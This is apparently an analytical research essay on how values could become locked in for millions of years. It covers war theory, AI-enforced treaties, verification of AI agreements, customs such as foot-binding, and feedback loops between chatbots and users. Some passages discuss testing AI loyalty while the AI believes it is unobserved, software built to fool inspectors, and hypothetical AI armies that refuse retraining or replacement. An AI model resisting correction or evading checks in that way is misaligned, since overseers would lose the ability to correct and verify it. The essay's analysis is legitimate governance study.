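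We will probably not meet aliens for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* cites models suggesting that we are unlikely to see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. So aliens are not much of an obstacle to lock-in lasting a million years, but they might well stop it from lasting trillions. Forethought's MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

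The expansion of the universe could eventually protect distant powers from each other, whatever weapons they have. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's prediction of an "Era of Isolation", beginning in about 150 billion years, when travellers could reach only the few dozen nearest galaxies. (Assadi, who also cites Ord, says that groups of galaxies will become isolated in tens of billions of years.) An institution that controlled all the galaxies within its reach at that point would never face outside interference again. However, two powers that shared a group of galaxies would still need some other protection from each other.

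The same expansion would break up any singleton that had spread across many groups of galaxies. Its central agency could no longer send orders or fleets to distant groups, so its values would last there only if each isolated part kept them without outside enforcement.

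## Treaties that bind rivals without a superior

Powers that can't rely on strong defences could agree not to attack one another, or not to race for unclaimed stars. If everyone kept to such an agreement, even values that slow their holders' growth could survive without an enforcer. But governments often fail to reach agreements that would leave all of them better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why this happens even when leaders are rational.

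### Why rational states fail to agree

Suppose two states want the same territory. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value by fighting. The first state then expects 50% of the value from a war, and the second expects 30%. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave the first between 50% and 70%. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why leaders fail to agree on such a split, private information and commitment problems.

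States know more than their rivals do about their own strength and resolve, and they often have reasons to mislead. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and revealing its war plans would have made them less likely to work. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

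Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let a state prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them easier to attack. But he warns that technology might instead make deception easier.

A commitment problem can remain even if neither side has any secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. Both would gain from an agreement to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep it without a sheriff to enforce it.

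States are in the same position if attacking first is a big enough advantage. Let *p*₁ be the chance that state A wins if it attacks first, and *p*₂ its chance if B does. Let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be the costs of war to each state, as fractions of what they are fighting over. No peaceful division can then last without an enforcer if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ.

For example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and each side loses 15% of what is at stake by fighting. Each state expects 55% from attacking first, so each needs at least 55% to stay peaceful, and no split can give both that much.

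Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. Even the leaders who saw a great advantage in attacking first in 1914 had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more often make other disputes harder to resolve, by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

Changes in relative power create another commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but it can't bind itself to keep the promise, so a declining rival may attack while it still has a chance. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. A state whose fixed values made it grow more slowly than its rivals would decline relative to them. Making concessions might not help it, because, as Assadi points out, a state that receives 60% of some disputed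 resources can use them to demand the rest.

### When repeated dealing is enough

Powers that expect to deal with each other repeatedly may keep their promises without an enforcer, because betraying now would lose them cooperation later. The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or betray. In an example from *Repeated Games*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does.

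Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, and each player cooperates until the other betrays, then betrays forever. Write *T* for the temptation payoff of 5, *R* for the reward of 3 and *P* for the punishment of 1. Let *δ* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. A player who cooperates gets *R* in every round. One who betrays gets *T* once and *P* in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

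*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the weight on the future must be at least 0.5.

This weight depends on how patient the powers are, how likely they are to keep dealing with each other, and how long a betrayal can go unnoticed. If a power discounts the future by 1% a year and its rivals would notice a betrayal within a year, the weight is 0.99. If they would take a century to notice, as they might between distant stars, it is 0.37. At this discount rate, the agreement holds only if they would notice within about 69 years.

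Assadi mentions farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have protected common land from overuse for centuries without relying on the state. Countries have also jointly limited CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In cases like these, one violation does limited damage, and the other parties are still there to respond.

Fearon points out that repetition can't help the gunslingers, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Suppose that in the model a betrayal destroys the victim with probability *q*. If the victim is destroyed, the betrayer gets 5 in every later round, and if it survives, both get 1. The betrayer then expects 5*q* + (1 − *q*) in each later round, which is more than the 3 it would get from continued cooperation if *q* is above one half. So a power will betray if it has a better than even chance of eliminating its rival, however patient it is. With a weight of 0.9 on the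 future, a chance of about 45% is enough.

AI might create such a temptation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. A state about to gain so much power would struggle to convince its rivals that it would never use that power against them.

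Financial penalties wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat. Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that countries signing environmental treaties should put large sums in escrow and lose them if they break the rules. He thinks peace treaties could in principle use the same method. But a deposit deters a state only if it is worth more than the state could gain by cheating, and a state that expected to conquer everyone else might also expect to get its deposit back.

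### Armies that cannot break the treaty

A different remedy is to use AI to make betrayal impossible to carry out. In Forethought's version, two countries write a treaty and align all their military and law-enforcement AIs and robots with it. Each country must be able to verify that the other has done so. If a president then ordered a surprise attack, the army would refuse. It would also stop the president from secretly building another army that would obey. Forethought thinks this would be possible, at least in principle, once people can reliably understand the inner workings of an AGI. Forethought also expects some such treaties to benefit both sides by helping them avoid war and economic conflict.

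*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a narrower version, in which each state's AI agents would loyally follow its instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. They wouldn't have to pursue the treaty's success as a goal. This is a less demanding design than an army devoted to the treaty, but it offers less protection, because an agent that merely refuses to attack might do nothing to stop its government from ordering a different machine to do it.

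*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more centralised solution, which it calls speculative. Rivals with very different values could agree on a set of goals that represented all their interests, jointly design AI systems to pursue those goals, and give the systems enough military power to enforce the compromise. The paper describes the difficulty of getting rivals to agree as a much larger obstacle to lock-in than the economic cost, and suggests that AI with arbitrary goals could solve the commitment problem.

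Forethought's remedy is to give each rival weapons that won't work if it tries to betray the other. The joint system is an enforcer that the rivals build together.

### What each side would have to check

Before giving up the option of attacking first, a state would need to know several things about its rival:

1. that the rival's AI really is loyal to the treaty;
2. that the AI it inspected is the one running in the rival's weapons;
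3. that the rival has no hidden army or data centre;
4. that nobody can later retrain or replace the AI.

Each party to the treaty would also need to know that the rival government controls its own AI. A state acts only through its agents, as *Law-Following AI 3* points out, and its promises are worth little if it can't show that those agents will carry them out.

Checking loyalty is the hardest of these tasks. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that testers might alter an AI's beliefs so that it is certain it isn't being tested, then watch what it does. This proposal is for an institution testing its own systems. To let a rival run the same test, a state would have to hand over a working copy of the AI that runs its army, which the rival could search for weaknesses.

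The two sides could instead run the tests on a jointly guarded computer that revealed only whether the AI had passed. But each would have to trust the testing software. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, based on a scenario in which two states check that each is dismantling real warheads. Entrants had to write software that looked legitimate to expert judges but let one state pass off other objects as warheads. The winner's program changed how many bytes it analysed, so that even an object with very little fissile material passed. A programming language that lets people prove that code does what it should might have prevented the trick, but the states could still misunderstand what the proof covered.

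Some writers expect AGIs to avoid the problem by reading each other's code. Assadi is unconvinced, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no more transparent to them than our brains are to us.

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of verifying how states use their computing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, consider rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of chips complied with the rules, and that there were no undeclared uses. The paper describes six largely independent ways of doing this:

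- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues found plausible ways round every obstacle they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested under pressure. They expect that states could bypass the chip features and external devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state determined to hide something.

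Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly conclude that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. A state that wanted an agreement before these tools were ready would therefore have to accept more intrusion.

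Neither approach alone would show that an army was loyal. Inspectors might prove which model a state had trained, and on what data, without knowing what the model would do in a war. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about AI rules in general. Even if inspectors can verify that a model meets a technical standard, someone still has to show that the standard achieves its purpose.

A treaty that relied only on catching cheats would also struggle to last. If each of the six methods independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, a cheat would escape all six about 1.6% of the time. With one attempt per century, the chance that at least one had succeeded would reach 50% after about 4,400 years. To last a million years, the treaty would have to make attempts extremely rare or leave the parties able to recover from a successful one. An army that never wanted to cheat would help much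 more than better inspectors, but its loyalty is hard to check.

### Whether anyone stands above the parties

Bostrom might count any of these arrangements as a singleton if it coordinated the world tightly enough. A narrower question is whether any agency can impose its decisions on every party.

A jointly built enforcer can hold rivals to a treaty if it is stronger than they are. The rivals must agree to create it, but it doesn't need their agreement afterwards. It is a central enforcer, though creating it doesn't require anyone to conquer the world.

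A jointly built system weaker than either rival might keep the peace between them. Suppose each rival has 45% of the world's military strength and the system has the other 10%. If the system always sides with the victim, an attacker with 45% faces 55%. The system alone couldn't force either rival to obey, so it isn't a central enforcer. The arrangement would fail if one rival became stronger than the other rival and the system combined, or if a surprise attack could destroy the victim before the system responded.

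If the parties keep separate forces and inspect each other, whether any agency stands above them depends on who interprets the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the general rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or having states set up special bodies to settle disputes. If each army relied on its own interpretation, no agency would stand above the parties. But two loyal armies might then disagree about whether a new type of spacecraft was a weapon, and each might sincerely conclude that the other side had broken the treaty.

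A shared court could prevent this. If every army automatically obeyed its rulings, however, the court could impose its reading of the treaty on every party without weapons of its own, making it a central enforcer in whatever area the treaty covered. The parties could avoid this by requiring judges from every side to agree, but some disputes would then never end.

Equipment for checking compliance could also be used for control, for example if a device that monitored a rival's chips could also shut them down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would prevent one party from using the equipment to dominate the rest. But the accused party's approval couldn't be required, or that party could block its own punishment.

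### A code that enforces itself

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would work without a joint army or court. The code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders, for instance by offering one another better terms of trade. Once enough agents followed it, the rest would have a selfish reason to join, and the code could spread to everyone.

The number of followers the code needs at the start depends on how much agents lose by following it and how much they gain. Suppose an agent loses 2 units by following the code and gains 10 if everyone else treats it as a follower. If only some of the others follow the code, the gain is proportionally smaller, so an agent is better off joining only when more than 20% of the others have joined. Below that level, followers do better by leaving, and the code dies out.

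Bostrom adds that followers must be able to monitor compliance. If a quarter of their judgments about who follows the code are wrong, honest followers miss some of the benefits and cheats receive some. In the example, this halves the advantage of following the code and raises the threshold to 40%. If 40% of their judgments are wrong, the benefits of the code barely offset the burden of following it, even when everybody joins.

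The code has no central enforcer to make everyone comply. It works only while enough agents find it worthwhile to reward those who follow it. A power that produced everything it needed would lose little by ignoring the code, and one that could eliminate all its rivals wouldn't need their favour. So the code might prevent small violations, such as breaking a trade agreement, but it wouldn't solve the gunslingers' problem unless its followers could also defend one another.

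The code might also be hard to change, even though nobody protects it from change. If its followers treated reformers as outsiders, a few agents who adopted a better code would lose more than they gained, so everyone might keep the old code even if they all preferred the new one. They could agree to switch on the same day, unless the old code required them to shun anyone who suggested it.

### Releasing one another from the treaty

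A treaty can solve a commitment problem by stopping each party from leaving on its own, even if the parties can still end it together. The Vienna Convention lets parties amend a treaty by agreement, or end it at any time if they all consent. An AI-enforced treaty could follow the same rule if its builders made every army loyal to the latest text that all parties had signed. The treaty might last a million years, but it would be revisable entrenchment because the parties could change it whenever they all agreed.

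The builders would remove this option if they made the armies loyal only to the original text. The armies would then refuse to let anyone retrain or replace them, even if every government wanted to change the treaty. A powerful joint enforcer with the same fixed loyalty would resist being disarmed. The weaker system described above couldn't, because the two rivals together would have nine times its strength. So a joint enforcer too weak to rule the parties couldn't stop them from changing the treaty if they all agreed.

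Founders might have reasons to rule out release by consent. Someone might seize a government and consent in its name, or deceive its leaders into agreeing. Some treaties also protect people who are not parties to them. *Law-Following AI 3* mentions possible agreements about the welfare of digital minds. If the states could release each other by consent, they could abandon such an agreement as soon as they all found it convenient.

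### How one veto can freeze the terms

Unanimous consent is much harder to get from many parties than from two. If each of ten parties has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept is about 35%. With a hundred parties, it is about 1 in 38,000.

The United States' Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to approve an amendment. In 1782, Rhode Island's refusal alone defeated a proposed tax on imports. Reformers later got around the rule by writing a new constitution that took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, but AI armies loyal to the original Articles would have stopped them.

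Giving every party a veto over amendments doesn't necessarily freeze a treaty if the parties sometimes change their minds. Suppose each of ten parties has a 50% chance of supporting an amendment in any given year, independently of the other parties and of its own past positions. All ten will support it in about one year in 1,000. But if one party's constitution forbids it from ever agreeing, and its AI keeps that constitution unchanged, the amendment will never pass. One power with frozen values could therefore freeze the treaty for the other nine, even if it couldn't conquer any of them.

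Majority voting would prevent this, but it would put the voting body above the parties. If any seven of ten powers could amend the treaty, and all ten armies automatically obeyed the new version, those seven could impose rules on the other three, and the dissenters' own armies would enforce those rules against them. The voting body would then be a central enforcer. A majority that could only repeal obligations, not create new ones, would have less power over the rest, but it could still repeal the ban on attacking them.

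The parties could instead let the treaty expire unless they all renewed it. One party's refusal would then end the terms rather than preserve them. However, a fixed expiry date would revive the commitment problem, because each side might prepare to attack as soon as its army was free to do so. Renewing early would reduce this danger. If the parties signed for a hundred years and voted every ten years on whether to restore the full term, a refusal at the first vote would leave them ninety years to negotiate a replacement or build up their defences.

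## Values that persist with no enforcer

Strong defences and AI-enforced treaties protect values by stopping others from interfering with them. Values can also last without this protection if the people in power never want to change them, or if nobody gains by being the first to change.

### Passing values on intact

A million years is 40,000 generations of 25 years each. A tradition has at least an even chance of lasting that long only if the risk of losing it each time parents pass it to their children is no more than about 1 in 58,000.

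MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes technologies that might bring the risk this low. One is immortality, which would make handovers unnecessary. Digital minds don't age, and medicine might stop ageing in humans too. The people in power when AGI arrives could then still be in power in the far future. Hanson objected that people who live forever can still change their minds.

People who chose not to live forever could design successors who shared their values. MacAskill expects the vast majority of new beings to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and he expects that parents will probably be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. He cites Max Planck's view that science usually progresses because older scientists die and a new generation with better ideas replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, it requires new people whose moral views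 were not mostly chosen for them. A society could lose this source of progress without a dictator, because most parents wanted children who agreed with them. If European parents in 1700 had been able to choose their children's values, many would probably have passed on their acceptance of slavery.

People might also edit their own preferences. MacAskill imagines a political extremist who makes his support for his party irrevocable to prove his loyalty. He thinks ordinary people might face strong social pressure to make similar changes, such as adopting an unshakeable abhorrence of views that their community considers racist or communist. Some of these edits would last because the person would have no reason to reverse them, as with someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep wanting this.

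This could gradually fix a whole society's values, because open-minded people can fix their values at any time but never reopen them afterward. If 1 in 10,000 open-minded people fixed their values each year, about 37% would still be open-minded after 10,000 years, and fewer than 1% after 50,000. The process would remain incomplete if some people never chose to fix their values, or if parents kept having open-minded children. The values that people fixed might also vary widely.

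### Four conditions for stability by default

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the world's values might stabilise by default, without much deliberate effort, under four conditions:

1. Civilisation has reached technological maturity, so no new technology can upset existing arrangements.
2. Humans are immortal, so there is less drift from one generation to the next.
3. People can cheaply align AGI with any goal, and it stays aligned.
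4. AI systems are equally good at getting resources and power whatever their final goals are, so no set of values has much of a competitive advantage.

The paper calls this combination "not very unlikely". It is one way lock-in might happen without anything like a singleton. The paper assumes something like a singleton only when it discusses how an institution could prevent disruption.

Some of the conditions may be stronger than necessary. For example, agents might not need to be immortal if they could design successors that kept their values closely enough. A small competitive disadvantage might also do little harm if territory were easy to defend.

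However, the conditions still allow values to change through conquest or reflection. The fourth condition implies that war wouldn't favour any particular values, but one power could still defeat another. This might not matter for global lock-in, since a conquest would normally remove a set of values from the world rather than add one. As for reflection, immortal people with perfectly loyal AI could debate ethics for a million years, and their AI would carry out whatever they decided. So the four conditions would make it easy for people to keep their values, but values would stabilise only if people wanted to keep them or eventually ran out of reasons to change them. The paper says only that values would "perhaps" stabilise.

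### Customs that nobody gains by leaving alone

Like Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, a custom can last even if everyone who follows it would prefer a different one. Suppose ten families in a village can take their goods to market on either of two days, and can trade only with families that choose the same day. The new day is better for trade, but everyone is used to the old one. A family's gain from each other family is:

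| | Other family chooses the old day | Other family chooses the new day |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the old day** | 3 | 0 |
| **Chooses the new day** | 0 | 5 |

A family that switches alone while all the others choose the old day gives up a gain of 27 and gets nothing. If all ten families switched, each would gain 45. Neither day needs an enforcer, because once everyone has settled on it, each family does best by sticking with it.

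Now suppose that each family uses last year's turnout to decide where to go, but occasionally picks the wrong day by mistake. The new day becomes the better choice once at least four of the ten families have gone on it. If mistakes are independent, the average wait before four or more families make one in the same year is:

| Chance that a family makes a mistake in a given year | Average wait |
|---|---|
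| 10% | 78 years |
| 1% | 500,000 years |
| 0.1% | 5 billion years |

When mistakes are rare, making them ten times rarer makes the wait for a switch to the new day about 10,000 times longer, because four mistakes have to happen in the same year. Switching back would require seven mistakes in one year. With a 1% chance of a mistake, that would take about 860 billion years on average, so over a long enough period the village would almost always use the new day.

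*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) shows that in games of this kind, continual random deviations drastically reduce the number of outcomes that can last in the long run. In a simple game with two possible customs, the custom that survives is the one that takes more simultaneous deviations to overturn, which isn't always the one people would prefer. For example, if families could sell plenty on the old day regardless of who else came, the old day might survive even though everyone would be better off if they all used the new one.

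In a town of 100 families with the same payoffs, 38 would have to make a mistake in the same year for the custom to change. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the average wait would be vastly longer than the age of the universe. Actual customs change much faster because people don't deviate independently. Friends copy one another, a war can disrupt everyone's habits at once, and people experiment more when a mistake would do them little harm. They can also agree to switch on a particular date.

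### How foot-binding ended

Foot-binding in China lasted for centuries even though the government opposed it for much of that time. When girls were about six to eight, their families bent their toes under their feet and bandaged them tightly, which crippled the girls and sometimes killed them. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that this was a convention of the marriage market. Parents who disliked the practice still followed it because a daughter with natural feet might not find a good husband.

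Mackie says that foot-binding lasted 1,000 years, counting from its supposed invention by a dancer at the court of Li Yu (937–978). The first clear record is an eleventh-century poem, and the practice was normal by the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, so it was a general custom for perhaps 500 years. In 1835, it affected between 50% and 80% of women, depending on the place.

China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665 and failed completely, despite threatening severe penalties. Another edict failed in 1847. The custom survived more than two centuries of official opposition. The threat of punishment couldn't assure parents that their neighbours would stop too.

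Missionaries found a way for families to abandon footbinding in 1874. Members of their society pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined for their children to marry one another, they could safely abandon the custom, whatever the rest of China did. Chinese reformers founded similar societies in 1883 and 1895 that collapsed because of local opposition, but the Anti-Footbinding Society, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

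Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where the proportion of girls and women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. The figures presumably describe girls who had reached the usual age for binding, since many older women would still have had bound feet in 1919. Most of the fall came after 1899, and the new Nationalist government banned foot-binding in 1912, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the fall was due to the ban. Mackie says that the upper classes in the larger cities had begun to give up the practice before the 1911 revolution, which suggests that the ban sped up a change already under way.

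Pledges are unlikely to be the whole explanation either. China had about 400 million people, so the society would have covered less than half a percent of the population even if each member represented a family of five. Educated opinion had turned against foot-binding by 1908, partly because reformers associated it with national weakness. Industrialisation may also have contributed, because factory-made cloth reduced the value of the spinning and weaving that girls with bound feet could do at home.

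Mackie predicted that pledges could also end female genital cutting in Africa, which he considers a similar convention. In 1998, he learned that villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, had independently invented the method. Mackie reports that the pledge succeeded there and that nearby villages then adopted their own. But campaigns against the practice have generally made slow progress, so pledges may work only in some conditions.

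### Marriage within caste

In India, the custom of marrying within one's caste has lasted much longer and still exists. Genetic evidence gives a rough idea of when it began. *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India* (2013) examines DNA from 73 groups, most of them descended from a mixture of two very different ancestral populations. Descendants of such a mixture inherit long stretches of DNA from each population, and these break into shorter pieces with every generation, so the length of the pieces shows roughly how long ago the mixing happened.

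The paper dates the mixing to between about 1,900 and 4,200 years ago. After that, marriage even between closely related groups became rare. *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, a later analysis of 2,762 genomes, also finds a major shift towards marriage within groups after the mixing.

The date is disputed. Basu, Sarkar-Roy and Majumder (2016), in *Genomic reconstruction of the history of extant populations of India*, put the change among the upper castes at about 70 generations ago. According to *The Geographic Origins of Ethnic Groups in the Indian Subcontinent*, this means more than 2,000 years, but other researchers think the custom began much later, around the time of foreign invasions of northern India. Seventy generations make about 2,000 years if each lasts 29 years and 1,050 if each lasts 15, so on either figure the custom is at least about 1,000 years old.

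Genetic data show who had children together, but not why. Basu and colleagues think the state contributed to the shift to marriage within castes, and link it to the Gupta emperors, who ruled much of northern India from the fourth to the sixth century and enforced Hindu codes of conduct. But the custom outlasted the Gupta empire by about 1,400 years, under many different governments. Some of them supported it; courts in British India, for example, treated many marriages between castes as invalid. Since 1949, Indian law has recognised such marriages between Hindus throughout the country, yet most people still marry within their caste.

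Local sanctions help explain why the custom could survive these changes of government. A caste council could expel a family that married outside the caste, and other members would then refuse to eat with the family or marry its children. Anyone who ignored the expulsion risked the same treatment, so people had a reason to punish rule-breakers even if they didn't care about the rule. Thousands of local groups could each enforce the rule this way without any central authority.

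This falls well short of hard freezing. Even a custom that people nearly always follow allows a lot of change over such a long time. If 1% of the parents in each generation came from outside a group, outsiders would account for about half of its ancestry after 70 generations. Families can also change the custom by agreeing to accept one another's children in marriage, as the Chinese pledge societies did. It may be harder to end than foot-binding, though, because families that abandon it have to find families in other castes willing to do the same.

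### People and AI that learn from each other

AI might create a new way for beliefs and values to sustain themselves. Developers train chatbots on what people write, and people then learn from the chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench people's existing beliefs, including false ones.

In the paper's mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new but imperfect measurement and tells an AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

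Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, *λ*₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, the threshold is crossed when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the product at 1.1, and all of them converged on a false value. With the product at 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth.

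The threshold is harder to reach if the AI gives each person less weight as the number of users grows. If it divides a total weight of 1 equally among them, the product is just *λ*₂, so the group locks in a false belief only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues similarly note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

They also simulated a conversation between 100 people and a trusted authority, with the language model GPT-4.1-Nano playing every part. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority could see everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary of them. In the example they describe in most detail, opinions started divided between two camps and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. On all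 four topics, the group ended up near one end of the range of opinion. However, 100 copies of one model may agree more easily than 100 people would, and the model's leanings may have influenced the result.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Variety in these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also checked whether the trend turned downwards when a new version replaced an old one, since the new version would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, it did at all three version changes they could study.

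A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users gave weaker results. All six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two effects were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A fall in the variety of people's messages also doesn't show that their values changed, since they may have found new uses for the chatbot. Experiments that randomly altered a chatbot's answers could test the hypothesis more directly.

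Even if the loop is real, people may be able to break it. Developers could stop treating users' opinions as independent evidence, and users could check what the chatbot tells them. People would also keep finding evidence against false beliefs about the physical world. Mistaken values might last longer, because no measurement shows that they are wrong, and the developers who could correct them may have absorbed the same values from the same AI.

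### Whether a minority could undo it

A small minority can greatly shorten the life of a custom. In the village with two market days, a 1% chance of a mistake meant an average wait of 500,000 years for a switch. If one family always went on the new day, only three others would have to make a mistake in the same year, and the wait would fall to about 12,000 years. With two such families it would be about 370 years, and with three about 15. Four could cause the switch by themselves. A minority whose members can trade or marry among themselves can end a custom even sooner, because they don't have to wait for anyone else.

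In Qiu and colleagues' model, a minority that stops listening to the AI can help the group correct its beliefs only if the feedback loop is weak. Suppose 10 of the 100 people stop listening. If the product was 1.1, it falls to 0.99, which is below the threshold of 1, and beliefs can recover. If it was 10, it falls to 9, which is still well above the threshold. In that case, the 10 people eventually learn the truth from their own measurements, but everyone else remains wrong, even though the AI still listens to those 10.

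Values that are copied exactly are much more resistant to persuasion. Suppose nine of ten powers have given all their citizens and AIs the same unshakeable values, while the tenth still debates its own. The tenth can't change the others' minds by argument or example, and no pledge will help, because nobody in the other nine wants to switch. This comes close to hard freezing if error correction keeps the copies intact and nobody can still edit them.

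The tenth power could still prevent global value lock-in, since at least one powerful actor might adopt new values. But it could undo the others' local lock-ins only by conquering them, and strong defences might prevent that.

The tenth power would also have to keep an open mind for as long as the others kept their values fixed. Without a central enforcer, nobody could force it to freeze its values, but its citizens might choose to do so. If the chance of this were 1 in 1,000 each year, the odds that the power still had an open mind would fall to even after about 700 years.

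## How likely hard freezing is, with and without a dominant power

The chance of hard freezing depends on whether one power comes to dominate the rest, and on how likely powerful actors are to freeze their values in either case. Let *D* mean that a central enforcer arises and *F* that hard freezing happens. Then

P(*F*) = P(*D*) × P(*F* given *D*) + P(no *D*) × P(*F* given no *D*).

Suppose someone thinks a central enforcer has a 60% chance of arising and, if it does, a 30% chance of freezing its values. If hard freezing requires an enforcer, its total probability is 18%. If independent powers would have a 15% chance of freezing their values if no enforcer arises, the total rises to 24%. If their chance would also be 30%, the total is 30%, however likely an enforcer is.

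Strong defences, binding treaties and exact copying probably give hard freezing some chance of happening without a dominant power. How large that chance is depends mostly on what people would choose to do.

### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that a singleton will probably form one day. He bases this partly on the historical trend of people organising themselves in ever larger units, from bands of foragers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend has exceptions. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

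He also expects surveillance, lie detection and AI to make central control easier. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations did after the two world wars. But cryptography might make central control harder, and people who thought the drawbacks or risks of a singleton were too great might resist it.

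The chance of a central enforcer must be lower than Bostrom's chance of a singleton, because he also counts shared values and self-enforcing moral codes as singletons. For example, if a singleton has a 60% chance of forming, and a quarter of singletons would have no central enforcer, the chance of an enforcer is 45%. His hypothesis also sets no deadline, so a singleton could form after several powers had already frozen their constitutions. In that case, it would not have been necessary for freezing them.

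### How a small lead could grow

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines how a small lead in AI might grow into dominance without a war. Davidson calls the piece speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. AGI might change this by letting a country turn its output directly into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In Davidson's simplest model, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has, after time *t*,

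*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. Suppose one country starts 10% larger than its rival. By the time its economy has grown tenfold, it is twice as large as the rival. After growing a hundredfold it is 11 times as large, and after a thousandfold 101 times. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it must fail at some point, and the size of the final lead depends on how much growth comes first. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

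Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and it would need more than half to outgrow the other countries if they traded among themselves. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might pass half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is already too large to rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

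Leaving the world market would also reduce a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. An isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making machines for chip factories. But if the economy doubled every year, it could recover in about 19 months even if output fell by two-thirds. Davidson thinks a government might accept that loss in return for permanent dominance.

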